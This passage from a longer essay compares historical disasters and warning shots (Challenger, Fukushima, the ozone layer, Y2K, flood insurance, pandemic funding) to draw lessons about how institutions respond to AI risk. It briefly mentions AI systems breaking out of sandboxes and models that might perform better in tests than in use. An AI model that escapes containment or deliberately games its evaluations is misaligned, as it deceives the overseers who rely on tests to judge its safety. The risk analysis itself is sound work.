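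| Leaded gasoline | Not to any one seller | Constantly, but out of sight | Small for each child, enormous in total |
| The 2008 crisis | Partly, and mostly afterwards | Perhaps once in several decades | More than many banks could pay |
| Everyday AI errors | Usually | Often | Usually within a company's means |
| An AI-assisted epidemic | Perhaps never | Not so far | More than any company could pay |

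Everyday errors are the AI risk most like boiler explosions, because customers usually notice them and an insurer that covers many AI systems can learn which systems to avoid. Testing AI systems is harder than inspecting boilers in one respect, because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a boiler is the same piece of iron from one inspection to the next.

Some AI harms may be more like leaded gasoline. Suppose a chatbot made ten million people slightly lonelier. No user could prove that the chatbot was responsible, and the company that sold it would have the best data on whether it was. AI research depends less on the sellers than lead research did in Kehoe's day, because outsiders can test many models themselves and AI companies have published some unflattering results about their own. But outsiders can't easily study unreleased models or see companies' records of how people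 use their products.

If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, it might be as hard to trace as lead poisoning and as rare and destructive as a financial crisis. A loss of control over AI might be easier to trace, but perhaps nobody could correct it afterwards.

Leaded gasoline also shows that people can learn the wrong lesson from a warning shot. The deaths at Bayway frightened the companies into making the additive safer to manufacture, but the exhaust from millions of cars stayed just as poisonous. Stronger sandboxes could be a similarly incomplete response to the 2026 break-ins.

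Boiler inspection is a more hopeful comparison, since inspectors could find a crack before the boiler exploded. Researchers can likewise look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior in an AI model before anyone gets hurt. But the inspectors knew which cracks were dangerous because so many boilers had already exploded, and researchers have no such record of AI catastrophes.

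## Past dangers that institutions were trusted to catch

Inspectors learned which boiler cracks were dangerous because so many boilers had exploded. But people can also watch a part fail for years and keep using it. NASA engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the space shuttle's rockets when the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the site, but had done little about it when one flooded the plant in 2011.

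Both cases count against the hope that institutions act once a danger is visible, but two others support it. Governments agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer while it could still recover, and programmers fixed the Y2K bug in the world's computers before January 1, 2000.

### The seals on Challenger

The shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, steel tubes of fuel that the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections. If hot gas got past the first, the second was supposed to stop it.

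In a 1977 test, pressure made the booster joint bend open, although Thiokol had expected it to close. An open joint squeezes its sealing rings less, so the second ring might not seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, took this more seriously than Thiokol did. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), they wrote in January 1978 that a tighter fit was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." A year later they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The investigators found no reply to either memo.

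Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring in each joint was not a dependable backup, and listed the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983 and kept flying.

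After a flight in February 1984 came back with more burned rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. Laboratory tests suggested that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The margin was 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, and Marshall concluded that the damage was no reason to stop launching. In little more than two years, Marshall and Thiokol had come to treat damage that nobody had expected as within limits.

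A safety test probably made the damage to the space shuttle's booster joints worse. NASA checked each joint by pumping air between the rings that sealed it, and in 1984 it raised the pressure. The air apparently blew holes in the protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Only one joint between booster sections had shown damage in the first nine flights, but more than half of the flights after the change had at least one damaged joint.

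### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of them and left black soot. Thiokol's engineers discussed the cold with NASA by telephone that evening, and their vice president, Bob Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

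George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior vice president asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

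Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to show its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove they would fail, and couldn't. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so nobody could have proved the boosters were safe either. The decision therefore depended on which side had to prove its case.

The evidence linking cold to seal damage was stronger than the people on the call before Challenger's launch realized. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rubber rings sealing the booster joints on a flight at 75°F, which made the cold seem unimportant. But the comparison left out flights with no damage. In the Presidential Commission's records, all four flights with joints colder than 65°F had burns or heat marks on the rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.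 A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, or that NASA had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the investigators' criticism that Marshall tended to handle serious problems internally instead of passing them on. According to the Presidential Commission, no one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

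### Normalization of deviance

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to expect to write about misconduct by managers who knowingly risked lives, but the original documents changed her mind. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even where the investigators thought they had broken them.

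She explained the disaster by the normalization of deviance, her term for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The engineers knew that the boosters worked but did not know why. Each time a ring came back damaged, they treated it as a new risk and looked for a cause. They usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it, and recorded the remaining risk as acceptable. Several flights might then return undamaged. When the next damaged ring appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and found it only a little worse.

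NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger was lost were less reassuring than they looked. If each flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38%.

NASA assigned people to challenge its engineers, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, too many for any reviewer to study. Reviewers relied on briefings from the engineers who worked on each part, so they could question only what they were told. Vaughan points out that rules requiring people to share more information can make the problem worse, because important facts get lost in the paperwork.

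This explanation also fits the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, 17 years after Challenger. A piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing seven people. NASA had seen foam come off before and had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff lacked independence and authority, much as the Challenger investigators had. Bad managers are a less likely explanation for two similar disasters so many years apart than for one.

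Vaughan may be too generous about the night before the launch. Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were safe, but that expectation did not hold that night. She is more persuasive about what people believed. All but one of the Thiokol engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. An organization can therefore be complacent about a danger while its staff hold reviews, follow the rules and feel careful.

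### Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a 3.1-meter tsunami, based on one that had reached a nearby port in 1960. It later raised its estimate to nearly 6 meters. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 meters above the sea.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel on earthquakes said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench, including the part near Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied this to the Fukushima plant in 2008 and calculated that the water could reach 15.7 meters. Managers doubted the estimate and asked a civil engineering society to study the method before they built any new defenses. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

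Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent waves of about 14 to 15 meters into the plant. The water flooded the backup generators, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was "profoundly manmade". The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the power companies for expertise. When regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electricity, they decided it was unnecessary and asked the companies to help write the justification. The commission also blamed a widespread belief that Japanese plants were already safe. Strengthening their defenses would have suggested otherwise, which could have encouraged lawsuits and demands to shut the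 plants down.

TEPCO's managers argued in their defense that experts disagreed about the 2002 panel's method. A Tokyo court accepted this defense in 2019 and acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, and higher courts upheld the verdict. But a company doesn't need to be sure of an estimate before it takes cheap precautions. One generator at the plant kept working because it stood on higher ground and did not need seawater for cooling, and it helped save two of the reactors there. Even if TEPCO's managers had believed there was only a 1-in-10 chance that their engineers were right, putting more generators uphill would have been sensible.

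### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the ozone layer and breaking apart, releasing chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

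CFC damage to the ozone layer was still a prediction, and CFC makers disputed it. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, partly because there were easy substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded similar readings, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

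Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had published firm evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Within a few years, as that evidence accumulated, they agreed to stop making CFCs almost entirely and to help poorer countries pay for alternatives.

The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted restrictions. But it could also make the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop rivals from undercutting it with CFCs. A company can therefore support a rule that it would have fought if the rule had applied to it alone.

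Outsiders could also check whether people were keeping the agreement. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and others traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions fell. United Nations experts now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some CFC substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

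The Montreal Protocol succeeded, but it came thirteen years after the warning that CFCs could destroy ozone, and people born after it was signed will be old before the ozone hole closes. The slow response still worked because the damage was gradual and reversible.

### The Year 2000 fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's program calculating the age of a loan made in 1995 would subtract 95 from 00 and get −95 years. This fault, known as Y2K, could affect payrolls, power stations and hospital equipment, and nobody knew in advance how badly.

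The Y2K bug caused trouble before 2000. A grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers in 1997 because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $100 billion in the United States, and $300 billion or more worldwide, on finding and fixing the fault.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A New York video store charged a customer $91,250 for a tape that its computer recorded as 100 years late. American officials temporarily could not process information from some spy satellites. The worst known harm was less visible and occurred at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a faulty program miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

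Many people decided that the danger from the Y2K bug had been imaginary. The economist John Quiggin argued more carefully that much of the money spent on fixing it was wasted. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had done far less than the United States or Britain, yet had few problems. Quiggin thought many organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

Defenders of the spending reply that countries that started late used tools and software fixes others had already paid for, and that some relied less on old computers. Both sides may be partly right, since a bank that couldn't calculate interest for a week would have been in serious trouble, but a small office could probably have lived with a printer that showed the wrong date. The comparison between countries suggests that some of the spending achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened without any repairs.

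This is an example of the preparedness paradox. When prevention works, nothing happens, so people conclude that the danger was never real. But how much a quiet outcome shows about the danger depends mostly on what people did beforehand. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Y2K was serious and a 50% chance that it was harmless, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing disaster if it was serious. After a quiet New Year, they should lower the chance that it had been serious only to about 47%. If nobody had made repairs, and a serious fault had only a 10% chance of passing quietly, they should lower it to about 9%.

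Preventing a disaster can remove the evidence that it was a real threat, but it doesn't have to if people can measure the cause separately. The ozone treaty mostly avoided this problem because scientists could measure chlorine in the atmosphere and watch the ozone respond.

### What separated the outcomes

| | Challenger | Fukushima | Ozone layer | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could check the danger? | Reviewers who relied on the engineers' briefings | A regulator in the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Scientists in many countries | Each organization, on its own computers |
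| When would harm come? | Unknown | Unknown | It was measurable by 1985 | On a known date |
| What else could people do? | Wait, then redesign the joint | Protect or move the generators | Use other chemicals | Correct the software |
| Who had to act? | One agency and one contractor | One company and its regulator | A few large producers and most governments | Millions of organizations, mostly separately |

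The number of people involved doesn't explain much by itself. A handful of managers could have stopped the Challenger launch, while millions of organizations had to prepare for Y2K. Those organizations didn't need an agreement, because each mainly protected itself by fixing its own computers. Protecting the ozone layer required an agreement, since a country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the whole cost for a small part of the benefit. That agreement was easier to reach because there were only a few large producers.

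Substitutes existed in all four cases, and the cases differed partly in what the people deciding stood to lose or gain by adopting them. Moving a generator uphill would have been cheap, but it would have meant admitting that the plant was unsafe. DuPont, by contrast, could hope to make money from new chemicals.

A deadline helps people avert a danger only if it marks when the danger will arrive. Everyone knew when Y2K would come, and no executive could postpone it. NASA's deadline was the launch date, which pushed managers to take the risk.

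Independence probably mattered most where the people running the system had something to lose by finding a fault. NASA's reviewers and Japan's regulator both depended on those people for information, while the ozone scientists could take measurements without DuPont's permission. Y2K required less independent checking, since a bank that wrongly believed its computers were ready would soon have found out. Still, four cases can't show how much each feature contributed, because several features changed together.

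### Failures that people remember and successes they forget

People pay more attention to disasters than to accidents that never happened. Reporters and commissions investigate nuclear plants that melt down, but rarely those that operate safely. This selection bias can make institutions seem worse than they are.

The Onagawa nuclear plant is far less well known than Fukushima Daiichi, though it was closer to the 2011 earthquake. The company that built it had put it almost 15 meters above the sea, partly because one of its leaders remembered stories of an ancient tsunami. Waves of about 13 meters reached the coast there, and the reactors shut down safely. Hundreds of local people took shelter at the plant.

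Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After an accident, investigators look for warnings about the part that failed, but usually not for warnings about parts that worked. If NASA's engineers had written equally alarming memos about 100 parts and only one ever failed, the memos about the O-rings would be much weaker evidence of negligence. They would still have justified some action, because seven people could die if a warning was right.

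Counting every attempt helps reduce the bias. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' estimate was therefore far too low even when all the successful flights are counted.

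The record can also be biased in institutions' favor. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the absence of such disasters from history can't show that institutions would prevent one.

### Applying these lessons to AI

In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, applied research on disasters like these to AI. AUC is a score for how well a model sorts cases into the right groups, and the title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about carmakers who blamed drivers for deaths that safer cars could have prevented. Kroll and colleagues argue that a high score doesn't make an AI system safe. Safety also depends on the people who use the system, the other technology around it, and the incentives of the company that sells it. They describe six lessons that organizations keep failing to learn:

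- Organizations underestimate risk, as NASA did with cold weather. AI developers may do so by treating good results on standard tests as proof of safety.
- Companies reward growth over caution. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX, which then had fatal crashes. At an AI company, safety reviewers may have no power to block a release.
- Rushed organizations cut safety first. The US Navy shortened an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service, and later lost it. Talk of an "AI race" encourages the same habit.
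- Staff learn to hide bad news. When Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe system. Investigators of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster did not find one broken part that explained it. Adding a filter to an AI model likewise doesn't make everything around the model safe.
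- Organizations blame the nearest person. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. A nurse who has to check an AI system's advice could end up in the same position.

Experiments have found that appointing an official critic has limited effects when colleagues see the role as a formality. The Challenger launch had real critics, but they failed because they lacked the power to stop it. Kroll and colleagues therefore emphasize deciding in advance which warnings will be decisive.

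Software companies already use a rule like this to keep their services running. If a company promises that its website will work 99.9% of the time, it can have about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers stop releasing new features until the site is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and leads to a review. The rule helps because managers agree to it before they are under pressure to release something. Managers had not agreed to Thiokol's 53°F limit in this way, so they could reopen the question the evening before the Challenger launch.

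Most of the evidence for these lessons comes from disasters, so it has the bias already described. Kroll and colleagues say that rushed work, weak controls and fear of bad news are widespread in the technology industry. If so, many companies must have these faults without suffering a disaster, and the faults alone are poor predictors of one. They also acknowledge that although a failure proves a system was unsafe, the absence of failures doesn't prove it was safe. They add that researchers have rarely tested whether the documents AI companies now publish about their models make anyone safer.

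Another doubt is whether the methods engineers developed for aircraft and reactors will work for AI, which Kroll and colleagues treat as an open question. Engineers normally write down what a machine should do, then look for ways it could depart from that. An AI model learns much of its behavior from examples, so nobody has written a full description to check it against.

They are also trying to prevent different harms from the ones people are accused of being complacent about. They reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI because they think it draws attention away from harms that real systems cause now. Someone who fears a loss of control can still use their advice about giving critics power, but can't cite them in support of that fear. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take existential risk more seriously, but warn that a local accident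 doesn't show how a disaster could spread, defeat every attempt to stop it, and become permanent, so each of those steps needs its own evidence.

AI also lacks some of what helped people act on the ozone layer and Y2K. Nobody knows whether or when an AI catastrophe will happen, and there is no equivalent of atmospheric ozone to measure. Developers would also find it hard to replace their most capable models without giving up much of what they sell. But only a few companies build those models, which could make an agreement easier, as it did for CFCs, which also had few producers.

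After the Challenger disaster, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint whose O-rings had failed. This corrective feedback worked for the O-rings, but not for the foam that later destroyed Columbia. It was possible because NASA still controlled the remaining shuttles and could keep them on the ground. O-rings also could not deliberately perform better in tests than in flight, as some AI models might.

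## Why attention to rare disasters fades

The effect of corrective feedback can also wear off. After a disaster, people buy insurance, pass laws or move to higher ground, and some years later they do less of all three, although the danger is much the same. A warning shot from AI might therefore make people careful for only a few years.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely pays close attention to a domestic problem for long, even if nobody has solved it. He thought attention depends less on how bad the problem is than on a cycle of rising interest and then boredom. The cycle usually has five stages:

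1. The pre-problem stage. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are by the time the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes people suddenly aware of the problem. They are frightened, but also confident that the country can solve it fairly quickly.
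3. Realizing the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars create smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people like to drive.
4. Gradual decline. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually entering its second stage.
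5. The post-problem stage. Interest returns only now and then, but the agencies and programs that began during the excitement almost always carry on.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also offer nothing exciting to look at, or no longer do. When television stopped showing riots every night, people lost interest in what had caused them.

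Downs expected a problem that had reached the fifth stage to receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had never discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of American government agencies, supports this to some extent. It reports that the government creates and reorganizes agencies most when public concern is at its highest or just afterwards. A short period of alarm can therefore have lasting effects if people use it to build something that keeps working after the alarm fades.

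### The tragedy of the uncommons

Downs was describing problems that millions of people already had, such as poverty. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, asked about catastrophes so rare that nobody alive has seen one. He called the neglect of such risks the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share. For example, when too many boats fish the same lake, each crew keeps its own catch but shares the loss of fish with the others. The crews can at least learn from empty nets and agree on limits.

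Wiener's conference slides, *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010), divide rare dangers by how easily people can picture them. Wiener thinks the public worries more than experts do about unusual dangers that come easily to mind, such as terrorism after a well-known attack, but less than experts do about extremely rare catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike.

Wiener gives several reasons for the neglect of rare disasters. People have had no recent event to frighten them. Politicians and executives get no quick reward for preventing a catastrophe that probably would not have happened anyway. People responsible for the danger may expect the government to rescue them, or may not survive to face any punishment. Wiener also cites the psychologist Paul Slovic on "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not keep up with the number of victims, so someone horrified by 1,000 deaths does not feel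 a thousand times worse about a million.

Wiener (2016) concludes in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best argument for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience, not that the risks are uncertain. A restaurant that is unsure whether customers will like a new dish can try it on the menu, but nobody can safely test a catastrophe that might leave no survivors.

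Wiener also warns against becoming obsessed with rare catastrophes. The list of scenarios to consider grows as less probable ones are included, and a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Institutions do sometimes act without a previous disaster. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in 1969, in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. But the three-week quarantine cost very little compared with the Apollo program and did not stop anyone from going to the Moon.

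People can also overreact to vivid dangers. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind can push people toward either action or inaction. When attention fades after a disaster, people could therefore be returning to neglect or recovering from panic.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Floods are a good way to study how attention to rare disasters fades, because Americans decide every year whether to insure against them. Ordinary home insurance does not cover floods, so households buy a separate policy from the federal government, through a program started in 1968. Flooding does not raise a home's premium, so a change in sales mostly reflects a change in demand.

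The economist Justin Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of every flood insurance policy to study the large floods of 1990 to 2007. He compared the number of policies per person in each town with the number the year before a flood, allowing for state trends. The number did not change noticeably in the years before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above the pre-flood level the year after. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level.

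Even at its peak, the rise in flood insurance was modest, and most households that had just seen their town flood still did not buy it. Only 3.9% of homes in the continental United States had a federal flood policy in 2019, according to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), so a 9% increase in that share would mean three or four extra homes in every thousand.

Gallagher also found that people responded to floods on the news. In towns that had not flooded but shared a local television market with a town that had, sales rose by about a third as much. People reacted just as strongly when the flood was far away, and it made no clear difference whether the flooded area had a similar history of floods to their own. This suggests that they were responding more to the coverage than to what it implied about their own risk.

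Most American towns have decades of flood records, so one more flood should not change anyone's estimate much. Gallagher describes how people form an estimate with a formula:

estimated chance of a flood = (F + a) / (Y + a + b)

F is the number of floods a person takes into account and Y is the number of years. The numbers a and b represent the person's beliefs before seeing any evidence. Someone with a perfect memory counts every flood and every year in full, while someone with a fading memory gives each event a little less weight every year.

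Suppose a town floods once every ten years and has just had its fifth flood in 50 years. The table leaves out a and b, and assumes that a fading memory loses 20% of its strength each year.

| | Year before the latest flood | Year of the flood | Five years later | Nine years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory | 8.2% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Fading memory | 3.0% | 22.4% | 7.3% | 3.0% |

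The true chance of a flood is 10% a year. A resident with a perfect memory always estimates it fairly closely, while one with a fading memory first overestimates the danger and then underestimates it. Gallagher found that perfect memory could not explain both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of its decline. Versions of the formula that gave old floods less weight always fitted better.

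Awareness of a disaster can fade in a town even if no resident forgets it, because people move. Gallagher estimated that 5.5% of residents were new to their county each year. If newcomers consider only the years they have lived there, the formula can often match the data without assuming that anyone forgets. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance declined faster in growing towns, but counties where more people arrived each year did not differ significantly from the rest.

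### How long people stay careful

Gallagher could count policies but not see who dropped them. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed individual policies between 2001 and 2009. Half of new policies lapsed within two to four years, with little difference between high-risk and low-risk areas.

Some of these households had moved. The researchers think others had short memories, misjudged the odds or needed the money for something else. People who made a small claim in their first year kept their insurance longer, while people who made a very large one dropped it sooner. Those with very large claims seem unlikely to have forgotten losing their homes, but they may have sold the property or been unable to rebuild.

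A legal requirement can keep people insured after they have stopped thinking about floods. Most homebuyers with a federally backed mortgage in a high-risk area have to buy a policy, and Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* suggests that people there keep their policies longer because of both this rule and the higher risk. But the rule works only if someone enforces it. After a 1998 flood in Vermont, officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no insurance, and that 45% of these uninsured homeowners had been legally required to buy it. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose multi-year contracts attached to the property, so that households would not have to reconsider the decision every year.

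People can forget even extreme floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in what is now the Czech Republic, a period with seven extreme floods. For about one generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depended on living witnesses.

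The change in where people built suggests that one generation or the other misjudged the danger, unless the safe sites had run out by the time the grandchildren needed land. Building near a river could have been sensible, since the land was probably fertile and an extreme flood came only about once in 130 years, but then it should have been equally sensible for the generation that had just seen a flood.

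### What voters reward

Voters give politicians little reason to keep preparing for disasters after the public loses interest. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after disasters, but gained none for spending on preparation.

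Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness. A president who moved $100 million from relief to preparedness would, by their estimate, prevent $1.5 billion of damage, much of it after the president had left office, but could expect to lose votes.

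This can happen even if voters forget nothing. A family knows who sent its relief check but may never learn that a new drain kept its house from flooding. As with the rational irrationality described earlier, voters would gain almost nothing from taking the time to find out.

### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Health officials have complained of the same pattern for years. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, described "a cycle of panic and neglect". It said governments increase their efforts during a serious outbreak, then soon forget about them.

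In the United States, funding to prepare for health emergencies declined after the crisis that prompted it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave states and cities about $940 million in 2002 for this work. By 2020 the yearly figure was $675 million, roughly half as much after inflation. The national stockpile handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. About 12 million were left when COVID-19 arrived. Congress was still willing to spend once an emergency had begun, and it approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for the Ebola outbreak of 2014.

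Even COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, does not seem to have broken the cycle. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan of about $65 billion over seven to ten years, comparing it to the Apollo program, and in 2022 it asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years. Congress did not fund either plan. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including about $10 billion a year in new international money. The Pandemic Fund, which opened that year to help fill the gap, started with pledges of less than $2 billion.

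In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the federal grants to states and cities and canceled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement that May, but postponed the difficult question of how countries that share samples of new germs would get the resulting vaccines. The United States did not take part and formally left the WHO in January 2026.

Some of the decline in spending was reasonable because emergency purchases, such as billions of dollars' worth of COVID tests, are not needed every year. Funding for state grants and the stockpile is better evidence of neglect because it pays for preparations that have to be in place before the next outbreak.

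Forgetting also explains the years after 2021 less well than the years before 2020. People remembered COVID-19, but many resented the school closures and vaccine mandates. Downs' third and fourth stages explain this better than forgetting does, because people had learned what they had to give up for a response. A frightening AI incident followed by unpopular restrictions could likewise leave people paying attention but less willing to accept the next restriction.

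### Whether people have a limited stock of worry

Attention may also fade because a new fear pushes out an old one. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry, and Elke Weber used the idea in 2006 to help explain why climate change did not frighten people more. If the idea is right, a person who becomes more afraid of losing her job will become less afraid of something else. American concern about climate change did fall after the financial crisis of 2008, but the recession also gave people a practical reason to dislike expensive climate policies.

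The pandemic provided a better test, because it gave nearly everyone the same large new worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and in the second survey people rated it as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention, using surveys and Twitter posts. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall in the same way. If anything, people who became more worried about one tended to be more worried about the other.

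It makes sense that risks compete more for attention than for worry, because attention takes time and worry mostly doesn't. A newspaper has one main headline a day, and a legislative committee that holds 40 hearings a year can add one on a new subject only by dropping one on an old subject, though its members could worry about both. This also fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about AI's immediate harms.

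A poll that measures only how worried people are could therefore miss a large drop in attention. Someone might call herself "very concerned" about pandemics every year from 2020 to 2026 even if she stopped reading about them in 2022.

### When fading is reasonable

Declining attention is a mistake only if the danger still justifies the earlier response. Gallagher considered whether towns had dropped their insurance because they had built better defenses, but most large flood-control projects were complete before 1980. Insurance coverage also rose and then declined after each flood in the same town.

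It is harder to say whether people were wrong to buy the insurance or wrong to drop it. Most households pay 30% to 40% more than the government expects to pay them in claims. A policy can still be worth buying, since few families can afford to lose a house, but someone with large savings might reasonably go without. Gallagher accepts that some households may have bought too much insurance right after a flood, though he thinks forgetting probably leaves people with too little.

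Cost also affects whether people buy flood insurance. After a reform raised many premiums, the number of new flood policies fell by 11% to 39%, depending on the size of the increase. Households that didn't buy may have thought about floods as much as before but decided they could no longer afford the insurance.

A few years without a disaster can be evidence that the danger is small, but the evidence is weaker when the suspected yearly chance is already low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After five years without one, she should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 37%. If she had been choosing between 1% and 0.1%, the same five years would lower the probability of the higher figure only to about 49%, so she should be almost as worried as before. And if the danger grows as AI improves, quiet years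 with weaker systems are weaker evidence about later years.

### Which findings could apply to AI

The studies of floods apply only in part to AI. They measure how people behave after suffering a loss or watching one nearby, and AI has caused many small incidents but no catastrophe for people to forget. Wiener's account fits extinction better, since he describes people never becoming alarmed enough in the first place.

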